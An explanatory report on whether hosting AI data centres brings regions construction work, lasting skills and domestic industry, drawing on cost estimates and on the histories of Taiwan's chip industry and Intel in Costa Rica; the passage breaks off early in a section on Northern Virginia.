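# Data-centre siting as industrial policy: construction jobs, lasting skills and domestic industry

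## What a host region can gain from a data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers that people use remotely. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) puts the typical older site at 1 or 2 megawatts (MW) of electrical power or less. Developers of new sites for artificial intelligence (AI) generally request more than 100 MW from the grid, and some request nearly 1 gigawatt (GW), which is 1,000 MW. According to the think tank IFP, 100 MW is about what 75,000 homes need. AI companies use this power for training, which builds a model by running very large computations over data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users.

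Governments compete to host data centres by offering tax breaks, grid connections and water. Many describe this as industrial policy, meaning government action to change which industries a place has, not only how much it invests. Governments promise voters construction work, lasting skills and a domestic AI industry, but a region can get the construction work without the other two.

### Equipment, owners and location

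The most expensive parts of an AI data centre are the chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, which they stack in wardrobe-sized frames called racks. Switches and cables connect the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one computation. The Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn expects a 1 GW site with Nvidia's newest chips to hold up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1m each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. At that density, a 100 MW site would hold about 350 racks.

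The rest of the building keeps those racks powered and cool. Transformers reduce grid electricity to a usable voltage. Batteries supply power for the first moments of a power cut, until generators take over. Chillers, pumps and fans remove the heat. Fibre-optic cables connect the site to outside networks.

Several parties are involved in a data-centre project, and they want different things from it. The chip maker sells the hardware. The owner may be a cloud or AI company that builds a very large site for its own computing (a hyperscale data centre). It may also be a landlord that rents space and power to other companies for their own machines (a colocation data centre). The tenant, if there is one, decides what the machines do. The electricity utility earns a regulated return on what it builds, which the consultancy CRA (2025) estimates at around 10 per cent on equity, so a large new customer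 gives it a reason to build more. The government grants permits, sets taxes and often arranges the grid connection.

Older data centres clustered near large cities because users notice delay. AI training exchanges little data with the outside while it runs, so an operator can put a training site wherever land and energy are cheap, according to Revelio Labs' *Data Centers are Spreading the AI Boom Beyond Tech Hubs* (2026). The French developer Mistral, for example, committed €1.2bn to an AI cluster in Sweden, and the research group interface attributes the choice to Sweden's cheap, largely low-carbon electricity.

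Remote regions can now bid for data centres that once went to Virginia or Texas, because the owner doesn't need customers nearby. For the same reason, the owner has many places to choose from.

### Where the money for a 100 MW site goes

Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that each gigawatt of server power costs $44bn in capital: $30bn for computing hardware and $14bn for everything else, including construction labour and land. That is about $4.4bn for 100 MW. The group's May 2026 estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, works out at $3.8bn for the same capacity, and Foxconn's estimate for the newest chips works out at up to $4.7bn. All three 100 MW figures are approximate because costs do not scale quite in proportion to size.

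Epoch AI assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in America, that machines run at 71 per cent of capacity on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to the electricity used. At 100 MW, that comes to about 709 million kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of $59m.

The wage estimates involve more guesswork. Advertised hourly pay for installation and maintenance workers is $10, or 42 per cent, higher at data centres than elsewhere, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. That implies about $34 an hour, or $70,000 for a full year. The table applies this rate to 100 operators and, for lack of a better figure, to 1,500 builders over two years. Both headcounts are illustrative.

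| Spending on a 100 MW site | Approximate amount | Who mostly receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | $3.0bn, again at each replacement | Chip designers and server makers, usually abroad |
| Building, power and cooling equipment, land | $1.4bn, once | Equipment makers anywhere; local and visiting contractors |
| Builders' wages, within that $1.4bn | $210m over two years | Local and travelling workers |
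| Electricity | $59m a year | The utility, power plants and fuel suppliers |
| Operators' wages | $7m a year | Mostly people who live nearby |

On these figures, builders' wages are about 5 per cent of the initial investment. Much of the rest of the $1.4bn buys manufactured goods, so not all of it stays in the region. The Bernstein analysis summarised in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts generators and turbines at about 6 per cent of total capital cost, transformers at 5 per cent, backup power supplies at 4 per cent and cooling at 4 per cent. A country with a strong electrical industry might make all of these, but most regions buy them from elsewhere.

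The imported share also grows over time, since the building outlasts the servers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment that modelled a 100 MW site in ten countries, assumes that owners replace the chips every four years, which means five sets of servers over twenty years. If each set cost the same $3.0bn, hardware would come to $15bn, electricity to $1.2bn, and all the wages in the table to about $350m, or 2 per cent of the total.

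The headline figure for a "$4.4bn investment" is a poor guide to local income because it includes spending on imports. A more useful measure is domestic value added, which counts only the part of a project's spending that becomes income inside the host country.

### Jobs and job-years

The work changes completely when a site opens, and so does the workforce.

| Phase | Main jobs | How long | Pay |
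|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | Electricians, plumbers, heating and cooling specialists | Often 18 months to several years | Up to 30 per cent above other building work |
| Fitting out | Installers of cabling, communication equipment and servers | Until opening, then at each replacement | About $34 an hour |
| Operation, on site | Technicians, network operators, maintenance staff, security officers | The life of the site | About $50,000 a year in one project description |
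| Operation, elsewhere | Sales, finance, engineering, remote monitoring | The life of the site | Varies widely, and the jobs may be in another country |

The construction premium comes from Quartz (2026), which also reports that crews once peaked at 750 workers, while the operator DataBank expected its Red Oak campus in Texas to need 4,000 to 5,000. Crews that large come from more than one town. Workers have been moving to Dallas from Arizona, where a power shortage has slowed building, with employers paying for their relocation and daily expenses. The $50,000 average comes from *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), which describes a hypothetical project with about 1,700 temporary local jobs for 18 to 24 months and nearly 160 permanent ones.

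Companies' announcements for real projects also include more construction jobs than permanent ones. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create*, reports that Meta expects more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction in El Paso, Texas, and more than 300 employees afterwards. Amazon forecasts a smaller imbalance at its campuses in north-west Louisiana, with 2,250 construction jobs and 750 full-time positions. These are company forecasts, and a peak crew is larger than the average crew over the whole build.

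Counting heads is a poor way to compare the two phases. A job-year, meaning one person employed for one year, puts them on the same scale. Take a site with 1,500 builders for two years and 100 operators for twenty:

- construction: 1,500 × 2 = 3,000 job-years
- operation: 100 × 20 = 2,000 job-years

Announcing "1,600 jobs" is misleading because 1,500 of them are in construction and will be gone in two years. Saying that the site creates "only 100 jobs" leaves out most of the work and ignores how long those 100 jobs last. There are fifteen construction jobs for every operating job, but over twenty years construction provides only one and a half times as many job-years as operation, and the two would be equal after thirty years.

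Job-years have their own weakness, because they treat all years of work as equal. A post that lasts twenty years can support a mortgage and a career, yet it counts the same as twenty people each spending a year in a temporary camp, which may bring the town very little lasting benefit.

### Indirect jobs and the but-for question

Developers often quote figures far larger than any of these. An Amazon executive told Skinner that the company's data-centre investments supported more than 270,000 American jobs in a single year, including jobs at equipment manufacturers and at local businesses that serve the workforce. Economists sort such totals into three groups. Direct jobs involve building and running the site. Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as a cable factory or an engineering firm. Induced jobs arise when workers in the first two groups spend their wages, for instance in restaurants.

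The usual tool for estimating them is an input-output model, which turns spending into jobs by fixed multipliers. In simplified form:

jobs = spending × share spent locally × direct jobs per dollar × multiplier

A Type I multiplier adds indirect jobs to the direct ones, and a Type II multiplier adds induced jobs as well. Suppose a model takes the $1.4bn of non-computing costs, assumes that half of it stays in the region, allows four job-years per million dollars and applies a Type II multiplier of 2. The result is 5,600 job-years, but it falls to 2,240 if only a fifth of the money stays in the region. These inputs are invented, but any estimate made this way changes in proportion to the local share. That share is often the least certain number in the calculation, so it is the first one to check.

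In a Brazilian forecast, the consultancy FGV Projetos estimated that a 100 MW AI data centre would generate about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and deployment, and would sustain about 1,860 permanent jobs. Dos Santos Filho (2026) cites these figures in *Data Centers* to defend the industry, and notes that the study relies on an input-output matrix and was commissioned by two companies, including the operator Scala Data Centers. The permanent figure is several times the on-site workforce that American developers usually announce for far larger projects.

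An input-output model also assumes that the workers would otherwise have been idle. This is unlikely to be true of American electricians at present. Quartz cites a shortage of about 439,000 construction workers in November 2025, most of them in skilled trades. A data centre that hires an electrician away from a hospital project may raise the electrician's wage, but it does not add a job to the economy. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid observe that methods that account for such displacement, including studies of sites after they opened, typically find smaller net effects.

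Some subsidised projects would have come anyway. The but-for share is the share of subsidised investment that came only because of the subsidy. If it is 25 per cent, a government that subsidises four similar sites with 100 operators each can credit its policy with 100 jobs, not 400.

Nobody can observe this share directly, but the Carnegie model gives some idea of what influences investors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW American site is worth roughly $10bn over its life. That value falls by $543m if the site is delayed by a year, by $441m if the price of electricity doubles, and by $338m if typical state tax incentives are removed. They conclude that speed matters most and that subsidies must be very large to change a decision. They acknowledge that their revenue assumptions are uncertain, but the ranking is plausible for a site that at first earns nearly $200m a month.

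Even so, $338m could easily decide between two neighbouring counties that offer the same grid connection in the same year, though it would rarely persuade a company to choose a slow site over a fast one. The but-for share would then be near 100 per cent for the winning county but near zero for the country as a whole. Subsidies might also influence the choice between countries. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers* finds that a 100 MW site has similar total costs in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and lists subsidies among the possible reasons for American companies' interest in the Gulf.

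### Three promises and the evidence for each

**Construction work** is the easiest promise to keep, because the project can't be built without workers and the work starts at once. Payroll data would show a local gain if it recorded how many job-years the project used, where the workers lived before it began, and what they were earning. A count of site passes doesn't include this information.

**Lasting skills** depend on learning by doing, in which people and firms get faster and better at a task by repeating it. An electrical contractor that has wired one data centre can bid for the next, and a technician who has learned to maintain liquid cooling can take that knowledge to another employer. Revelio Labs finds pay premiums of 20 to 40 per cent for data-centre skills and notes that many operators now train people on the job, so workers have a chance to learn valuable skills. However, its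 analysis relies on job advertisements, which show what employers want but not what workers went on to do.

To show that a data centre gave a region lasting skills, a study would have to follow people and firms after the site opened. It would need to check whether apprentices finished their training and were still in better-paid work five years later, and whether local contractors won business in other regions. If a travelling crew did the specialised work and then left, the region did not keep those skills.

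**Domestic industry** is the most ambitious of the promised benefits and requires the most from the host. It develops mainly through supplier linkages, in which local firms sell to the investor and learn to meet its standards. Almost no host can expect to supply the chips. Electrical equipment is a better prospect because it makes up a good part of capital cost and is scarce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report average waits of more than two years for large transformers in North America. A government that wants its data centres to lead to domestic industry might do better to attract a transformer factory than a second data centre.

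A region may also gain through clustering. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026), a paper on policy in the American state of Georgia, argues that data centres attract other technology companies, which want to be near reliable computing and good networks. This is more convincing for an urban hub where many companies exchange traffic than for a remote AI training campus, which operators can put there because no one needs to be near it. Good evidence of a domestic industry would include local firms selling to the site and then to other customers, former staff founding new companies, and exports. These are all forms of spillover, meaning knowledge, skill or business that reaches people whom the investor does not pay directly.

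Tax revenue is another benefit of hosting, though not an industrial one. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Skinner that the largest local benefit is revenue, not employment, and that towns can earn a lot from sales taxes if they have not waived them. Most American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI's cost model sets it at zero. The model also allows for abatements, agreements in which a government gives up part of an investor's property tax for a number of years. Where governments do collect tax, they can spend it on schools or technical colleges, which may do more for local skills than the data centre itself.

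The case against hosting follows from the spending figures. A finished site employs few people, buys most of its equipment abroad and may serve customers far from the town. It also takes up electricity, water and land that another employer might have used. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid add that tariffs can spread the cost of new power lines across all of a utility's customers, so that households help to pay for the connection. Hosting can still be worthwhile, but the outcome depends on the terms the government secures. Its bargaining position is strongest before construction starts, when a faster permit or connection is worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the owner.

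### Three meanings of sovereign compute

National governments often also argue that hosting data centres gives the country "sovereign compute", or computing it controls. The phrase can mean at least three different things.

The first gain is that the machines stand on national soil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can tax and inspect a site within its borders, enforce rules on where data must stay, and press the operator to work with local partners. It has more leverage over a company that has sunk billions into the country than over one that serves it from another continent.

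The second is ownership and legal control, which determines who gets computing power when it is scarce. A Microsoft data centre in Kenya, one of the Carnegie study's examples, remains largely foreign-operated, and Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there. The owner is also subject to its home government's sanctions and export controls, which could restrict supply.

The third gain is the ability to design, build and run the system, including repairing it, replacing its chips and training useful models on it. No country has this in full, because advanced chips depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan and Nvidia in the United States. A narrower, realistic goal is to have enough engineers and domestic firms to operate a site if the foreign partner leaves.

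A land deal can deliver sovereign compute in the first sense, location, in a couple of years. The second sense requires money or law, and the third requires people, so it is close to the promise of lasting skills. When a government announces sovereign compute after signing a lease with a foreign cloud company, it has usually secured only the location.

### The work that computing makes possible elsewhere

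Defenders of data centres argue that counting operators misses the purpose of the building. Dos Santos Filho argues that a data centre should also be judged by the jobs its infrastructure makes possible in software companies, banks, universities and hospitals. This argument has force, since few people would judge a port by the number of crane drivers it employs.

But those jobs count as a gain to the host country only if the users are in the country, can get capacity at the site, and are doing something they could not have done with computing from abroad. They cannot get capacity if a single foreign developer has rented all of it.

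The last condition is the hardest to meet, because customers can use computing located abroad. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged for one class of AI chip in January 2026, prices in most of their ten countries were within 10 per cent of one another, with South Korea 23 per cent higher. If that pattern holds, a software company in a country with no AI data centre pays about as much as a competitor located next to one. The exceptions are users who cannot or should not send their work abroad, such as a hospital bound by rules on patient records or a defence ministry that fears losing access in a crisis. A domestic site makes new work possible for these users, provided its owner reserves capacity for them.

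## Two earlier episodes: chip making in Taiwan and Intel in Costa Rica

Taiwan and Costa Rica both tried to build domestic chip industries from foreign technology long before AI data centres existed. In 1976 Taiwan bought training for its engineers from the American electronics company RCA, and built its own factory for them to run. In 1996 Costa Rica persuaded Intel, the American chip maker, to build and own a plant there. Taiwan now has the world's largest contract chip maker. Costa Rica still has an Intel design centre, but Intel has twice decided to close its factory there.

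The two countries also took on different stages of chip making. In fabrication, a factory prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. In assembly and testing, workers cut the wafers into chips, package them and check that they work. Intel's Costa Rican plant did only assembly and testing, while Taiwan set out to learn fabrication, which is much harder.

### Taiwan before the RCA licence

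In the early 1970s, Taiwan's chip industry consisted of foreign companies' assembly plants and one small local transistor maker, according to *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, a case study by the US National Academies. Texas Instruments, Philips and others had come for low wages and duty-free export zones. Their Taiwanese staff learned how to run a factory well, but not how to make the chips.

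In 1973 the economics minister, Sun Yun-suan, merged three laboratories into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a public body set up to acquire technology and pass it on to Taiwanese companies. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts its first budget at NT$210m, about $16m in today's money, and its staff at 400, ten of whom had doctorates. Sun kept ITRI under his own ministry rather than the science council, so it was accountable for commercial results.

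Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer at RCA, drew up the chip plan in 1974, and a committee of ethnic Chinese engineers working in America advised on it. They wanted ITRI to run a demonstration factory and sell its chips abroad, rather than have a supplier build a plant and hand it over ready to run. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) recounts that some officials and Chinese-American engineers objected, arguing that the government should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing and sales to companies.

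### What the contract with RCA covered

Ding-Hua Hu, who headed the project, described the negotiations in the Computer History Museum's interview series *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2012). ITRI sent its request to about 30 American companies. It had NT$489m (about $12m) to spend over four years, and the chip maker Fairchild wanted that much in royalties alone. RCA first asked for $7.5m but settled for about $3m after Hu argued that some of his staff had experience and needed less training. That left about $9m for the plant and everything else.

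RCA probably accepted the lower fee because it needed money. Ding-Yuan Yang, who led the trainees, told the museum that chip makers on America's East Coast were in financial difficulty at the time. Other companies refused to sell their technology or asked an impossibly high price.

RCA's technology was also old. Its process made circuit features 7.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, when the most advanced processes in the United States made them 3 microns wide, according to the trade outlet Business Next. But the process was reliable and good enough for electronic watches. It also produced an early form of CMOS, a type of circuit that uses little power and later became the industry standard.

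Several terms of the deal gave Taiwan practical ability as well as documents:

- RCA trained Taiwanese engineers in its own factories for more than 300 person-months.
- Ten of the trainees learned to design chips. Hu said that RCA was the only one of the last seven candidates to agree to this.
- ITRI got RCA's library of several hundred circuit designs at a low price, so its designers could revise an existing circuit instead of starting from nothing.
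- RCA guaranteed a yield (the share of chips that work) of at least 17 per cent, provided that ITRI bought the same equipment as RCA.
- The training included procurement, cost accounting and production planning.

If the whole $3m had gone on training, each person-month would have cost about $10,000. The real figure must be lower, because the fee also paid for the licence.

### How the engineers learned

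ITRI signed the agreement on 5 March 1976 and sent the first 19 engineers in April, according to *Chintay Shih*, the IT History Society's biography of one of the team leaders. About 36 people went in all. Designers stayed for twelve months, process engineers for nine, and some others for only a week or two. One group studied design in New Jersey, and others studied manufacturing in Ohio, equipment in Florida and quality in California.

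At first each trainee worked beside an experienced RCA employee. Later the Taiwanese engineers ran the night shift by themselves. American unions restricted who could touch production-line equipment, and getting permission for the trainees took about a month of talks. Yang told his team to write down everything they saw, even the type of cleaning tissue, because the factory's staff did not always know which details mattered.

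He also insisted on taking a Taiwanese design through the whole process. The chip, a controller for high-altitude balloons intended for psychological warfare against mainland China, did not perform well. But while making it, Yang discovered that the contract left out photomasks, the templates used to print a circuit onto a wafer. ITRI bought the technology from IMR, another American company. It also sent people to Hewlett-Packard to learn quality control, another weak point at RCA. If the engineers had studied RCA's manuals without making a chip, they might not have noticed the missing photomasks until their own plant was ready to open.

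The yield guarantee required ITRI to buy the equipment RCA chose, but Taiwanese law required public bidding for large purchases. Robert Tsao, another of the trainees, told the museum that he got around the law by buying through a government trading office in New York. Investigators then pursued him for almost a year. The engineers had also learned enough to disagree with RCA. They argued that its ion implanter, a machine that drives charged atoms into silicon, had an outdated design. RCA said it would not take responsibility for equipment that ITRI chose itself, and ITRI accepted the risk.

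### The pilot plant

The original plan was for something closer to a laboratory, making 500 wafers a week, but Hu's team built a plant that could make 4,000. Hu explained that a laboratory would only have proved that Taiwan could make a chip, and he wanted to find out whether it could make one as cheaply as its competitors. The larger plant also had to sell its output to pay for the next batch of materials.

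The plant began its pilot run at the end of 1977 and reached a yield of 70 to 80 per cent. The guaranteed yield was only 17 per cent, but Tsao pointed out that RCA had set the target low and that ITRI had newer machines. RCA's own factories are a fairer comparison, and Asterisk puts their yield at about 50 per cent. Yang said ITRI also did better because it had put university graduates on the production line.

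Selling the chips was harder, because Taiwanese companies did not trust chips from a research institute. The first buyer was instead a Hong Kong watchmaker who had studied with one of the team leaders. Money ran short, and for a time the staff took a 20 per cent pay cut. By 1978 the plant was making over a million chips a year, mostly for watches. Yang thought the commercial side was essential to what followed, because people at the plant learned sales, accounting and management and could later run companies.

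### UMC and TSMC

Private investors still considered chips too risky, so in 1980 the government created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) and took 44 per cent of it. According to the National Academies, 31 ITRI staff moved to the new company with much of the electronics laboratory's equipment. Asterisk says that ITRI also gave UMC the pilot plant. But Tsao, who ran UMC, said that ITRI kept the plant and competed with UMC, which had to hand over 15 per cent of its shares in return for technology. Yang, who stayed at ITRI, also remembered conflicts between the plant and UMC, so Tsao's account is probably more accurate.

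UMC started production in 1982 and soon benefited from a lucky surge in demand. In 1983 Taiwan's telephone exports rose from 4 million to 24 million units, and American and Japanese suppliers could not make enough dialling chips, which UMC also made. The boom ended within the year. UMC then had nothing to manufacture for almost six months, and began to widen its product range.

The second company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), began in 1987 as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs and sells none of its own. Its founder, Morris Chang, had spent more than 20 years at Texas Instruments before he came to lead ITRI. He took about 130 ITRI staff with him to TSMC. The government held 40 per cent of the shares and Philips held 26.6 per cent. Philips also licensed its manufacturing process to TSMC, bought some of the output, and protected TSMC from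 patent lawsuits through its own agreements with other chip makers.

TSMC did get a plant. Tsao says that ITRI spent five years and $100m on a second demonstration plant, then leased it to TSMC for $2m and gave the company $7m in support. Tsao ran TSMC's main rival and says that the foundry idea was his, so he is not neutral. But if his figures are roughly right, the second plant cost the state about thirty times as much as the RCA licence fee.

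ITRI also planned for its staff to leave, whereas a private company would have counted many of these departures as a loss. Asterisk reports that ITRI aimed for 15 per cent of its staff to go each year, and that about 85 per cent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. By the late 1990s, about 40 per cent of managers in the neighbouring Hsinchu science park had worked at ITRI. According to the National Academies, 13,000 people moved from ITRI into industry between 1973 and 2008.

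### How much of Taiwan's success the licence explains

Taiwan had advantages that a contract could not provide, including its emigrants. Yang and two other leaders had doctorates from Princeton, and by 2001 an estimated 4,292 engineers had returned from abroad to work in the Hsinchu park. But most returned after the industry had started to grow. Hu said he could find only two people with American experience at the beginning. The rest of his recruits came largely from Texas Instruments, Philips and other foreign plants in Taiwan, or from Taiwanese chip companies that had failed.

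Taiwan had hosted foreign factories for about ten years before it bought any training, so the contrast with Costa Rica is less sharp. The historian Honghong Tinn, in the Computer History Museum's *Taiwan Rising*, credits an existing network of universities, factories, start-ups and hobbyists with preparing skilled labour. The foreign plants gave Taiwan people who were ready to learn from RCA, but nobody had organised them to do so before ITRI did.

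Military rule helped as well. Graduates could fulfil their military service by working at ITRI for four years, which brought in about 400 a year from the best universities at a cost few other governments could match. The project's $12m budget does not include the harm martial law did to workers. RCA had its own factories in Taiwan, where women assembled components. Chiu's *Human Circuits in Cold War Taiwan* argues that the same regime that made the technology transfer possible also suppressed the labour organising that might have exposed toxic hazards in those factories.

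Chang later said that ITRI fell further behind Intel and Texas Instruments after the RCA licensing deal because it lacked a real commercial base. Taiwan closed the gap only with the foundry model and Philips's newer process.

Attempts elsewhere turned out worse. France's Plan Calcul, which began in the 1960s, subsidised companies meant to rival IBM in computers, but none became competitive. Asterisk attributes this to a desire for national prestige and the lack of an electronics industry that could absorb the technology. The second reason is doubtful, since France had large electronics companies such as Thomson-CSF. Hungary is a closer parallel because it bought chip technology from Fairchild in 1978. *Fairchild contract for mass production of integrated circuits* describes a seven-year agreement that covered manufacturing and testing equipment and all the data needed to design and run a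 plant. This thorough contract was not enough to make Hungary a major chip producer, though the country's planned economy and Western export controls may have been to blame rather than the contract itself.

ITRI could not always repeat its success. Taiwan made biotechnology a priority in 1982, and thirty years later the National Academies doubted that the modest results had justified the investment. A 1993 alliance to make flat-panel displays broke up because its members could not agree on a technology. About three in ten of the later spin-offs that ITRI's investment arm funded succeeded.

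### Why Intel came to Costa Rica

Costa Rica had no equivalent of ITRI's chip project. Its investment agency, CINDE, decided to pursue one company that was almost too large for the country. According to The Tico Times' *Intel marks 15 years in Costa Rica* (2012), Costa Rican officials met Intel 19 times before the company agreed to build on a 52-hectare site in Belén, near the capital. The choice surprised Mexico, Brazil and Chile, which were also competing for foreign investment.

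Costa Rica offered Intel a place in a tax-free zone and promised to make improvements the company needed. The World Bank's *Costa Rica wins big with Intel* says that Intel's requirements pushed the government to upgrade infrastructure immediately, which also helped other investors. The country also had a long record of political stability and a well-educated workforce for its income level. The Tico Times gives the initial investment as $115m, while the World Bank describes a $300m plant.

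tutor2u's *The impact of a multinational company in Costa Rica* reports that in one early year the value of the Intel factory's output almost tripled, while the rest of the economy grew by about 3 per cent. National income rose by only 2 per cent, because Intel's profits left the country. Gross domestic product overstated the gain to Costa Ricans because it counts all production within the country, whoever owns it. The president of the central bank complained that the country had replaced its dependence on coffee and bananas with dependence on Intel.

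The plant did lead to more skilled work. Three years after it opened, Intel decided to add a centre for software and chip design, and its venture capital fund invested in a local software company, according to *Costa Rica's Development Strategy Based on Human Capital and Technology*. By then the country had the highest software exports per person in Latin America. Intel was only partly responsible for that, since the software firms had their own founders and customers.

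Intel also worked with the Instituto Tecnológico de Costa Rica, a public technical university, on short courses for technicians, and the World Bank lists educational institutions among those that benefited. These courses could outlast the factory if they taught skills that other employers wanted.

The consultancy CEFSA called Intel's impact "clearly positive" in a 2006 study, according to The Tico Times' *Intel's Impact on Economy Huge, Report Says* (2006). One of the study's researchers, Alberto Trejos, was a former Costa Rican foreign trade minister, and the plant was still growing when the study came out.

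### What stayed when the factory closed

| Date | Intel's decisions in Costa Rica | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Closes assembly and testing, keeps engineering and design | 1,500 lost, about 1,000 kept, 200 to be added |
| 2020 to 2022 | Invests close to $1bn and brings assembly back | More than 1,750 people hired |
| 2023 | Runs assembly, design and corporate work side by side | More than 3,560 employees and about 4,200 contingent workers |
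| 2025 | Announces a second closure of assembly and testing | Total losses not disclosed |

The first row comes from The Tico Times' *Intel to close Costa Rica chip assembly plant, lay off 1,500 workers* (2014), the second from CINDE's *In the last two years INTEL invested close to USD $1billion* (2022), and the third from Intel's *Costa Rica Community Impact Report* (2024). Contingent workers are on temporary or outside contracts, so more than half of the 2023 workforce did not have a permanent Intel job.

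In 2013, the year before the first closure, Intel accounted for 13.7 per cent of Costa Rica's exports of goods and services, according to LATAM FDI's *Intel is committed to innovation and development in Costa Rica*. Naranjo (2025) calculates in *Intel to close Costa Rica assembly plant* that when assembly returned, exports of "transformation services", the category that includes Intel's assembly work, rose from about $114m a year to $750m. The planned closure could reverse most of that increase just as quickly.

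Both times, Intel moved the work to Asia. In *Steps in the Right Direction* (2025), it explained that it had invested too much too soon and that its factories had become fragmented and underused. It decided to consolidate assembly and testing at its larger sites in Vietnam and Malaysia, and cancelled planned projects in Germany and Poland. Intel did not cite the quality of Costa Rica's workers as a reason in that announcement. The Hanoi Times (2025) reported in October that Intel was already recruiting production technicians in Vietnam. The drug company Pfizer and the chip maker Qorvo were also restructuring in Costa Rica that summer, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Faces Economic Blow as Intel, Pfizer, and Qorvo Announce Restructuring* (2025).

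Engineering work continued through both closures. Intel's current page for the site, *Investing in Costa Rica for more than 27 years*, describes a design centre and corporate functions. The work probably lasted because an experienced design team takes years to replace, while an assembly line has to compete on cost with larger lines elsewhere. If so, Costa Rica's most lasting gain was work that did not exist when Intel chose the country. But Intel still owns the design centre and could decide in California to close it. Taiwan's government, by contrast, owned large stakes in UMC and TSMC when they started.

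### What suppliers gained

Firms can also learn from supplying a factory. Intel says that it buys from local businesses, but its total purchases would not show whether those businesses improved. In *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*, Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez (2022) studied this question using Costa Rican tax records of sales between firms, which let them see when a domestic firm first sold to a multinational and what happened to it afterwards.

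Simply comparing suppliers with other firms would be misleading, because multinationals tend to choose firms that are already good. The economists used an event study, which lines up firms by the year of their first sale to a multinational. In simplified form:

log of employment = firm effect + year effect + effect of years since the first sale

The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the year effect removes booms and slumps that hit all of them. Firms made their first sale in different years, so those that had not yet made one serve as a comparison group for those that had. The estimate can still be wrong if a firm wins its first contract just as it is improving for another reason, such as a new manager.

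The economists could partly check this using records from Productive Linkages, a programme that matches multinationals with local firms and is run by Costa Rica's export agency, Procomer. The records allowed them to compare firms that won a contract against candidates that did not.

Four years after the first sale, suppliers employed 26 per cent more workers than they otherwise would have. Total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials, was 4 to 9 per cent higher. The economists thought it unlikely that extra demand or more honest tax reporting explained these results.

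Suppliers' sales to other customers fell sharply in the first year, probably because they devoted their limited capacity to the new buyer, and then gradually recovered. In a 2019 version of the study, Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues found that these sales eventually grew by 20 per cent, as suppliers won more customers and sold more to each. A firm that had only become dependent on one large buyer would not show this growth. In surveys, managers mentioned new management practices and a better reputation. Reputation can win customers without making a firm more productive, so not all of the growth in sales reflects learning.

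The study covers multinationals in both services and manufacturing. It does not measure Intel's effect separately, so it cannot show whether Intel's suppliers did better or worse than average. Some of the 13 extra workers in the example would probably have had jobs elsewhere anyway.

### The channels that carried learning

The two episodes suggest four ways a foreign company's knowledge reached local people and firms, and each way raises a question about data centres.

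| Channel | Evidence | Question for a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers on site who practise the difficult work | RCA's trainees ran night shifts; Intel's designers outlasted its factory | How many engineers stay after opening, and can they change the system? |
| Repeated local purchasing | Costa Rican suppliers grew after their first sale to a multinational | What does the operator buy locally every year? |
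| Staff who move to local firms | About 85 per cent of ITRI's leavers joined Taiwanese companies | Which nearby employers could use the same skills? |
| A domestic body with a duty to spread knowledge | ITRI trained people, sold services and created companies | Does the agreement give anyone this job? |

A small workforce does not rule out learning. RCA trained only about 36 people, fewer than the 100 operators in the earlier example of a 100 MW site, and some of those trainees went on to lead Taiwan's largest chip companies. But they had studied the entire process, from circuit design to cost accounting. An engineer who redesigns a data centre's cooling system may also learn a great deal, while a technician who replaces failed parts by following the owner's manual learns much less, even over twenty years.

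Most host countries import replacement servers for data centres, so local firms have a better chance at electrical maintenance, cooling repairs and building work, provided the operator doesn't give all of this work to a foreign contractor. Construction contracts are much larger, but a builder may get only one and has little chance to use what it learned unless someone builds another site nearby.

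Staff can spread their skills locally only if there are other firms nearby to join. ITRI's engineers could find their next employer close by, in the Hsinchu park. The operator of a remote training campus may be the only company within a hundred kilometres that needs people who understand liquid cooling. A technician there who wants a better job would then have to leave the region.

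## Northern Virginia: the largest cluster of data centres

Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, has about 13 per cent of the world's reported data-centre capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's auditor. JLARC counted about 340 data-centre buildings in Virginia, with about half of the industry in Loudoun County. Technicians in the region can often find a better job nearby. If data centres can create lasting skills and local firms, the evidence should be here. But the cluster is so unusual that some studies of American counties leave it out.

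### How the cluster formed

In 1992 a group of network companies opened MAE-East, an internet exchange point where separate networks pass traffic to one another, in an office building in Tysons Corner. Data Center Dynamics reports that about half of all internet traffic in the early 1990s went through it, and that it later expanded into a room in an underground car park across the street. According to VEDP, Virginia's economic development agency, the National Science Foundation soon gave it a grant and made it one of four national access points.

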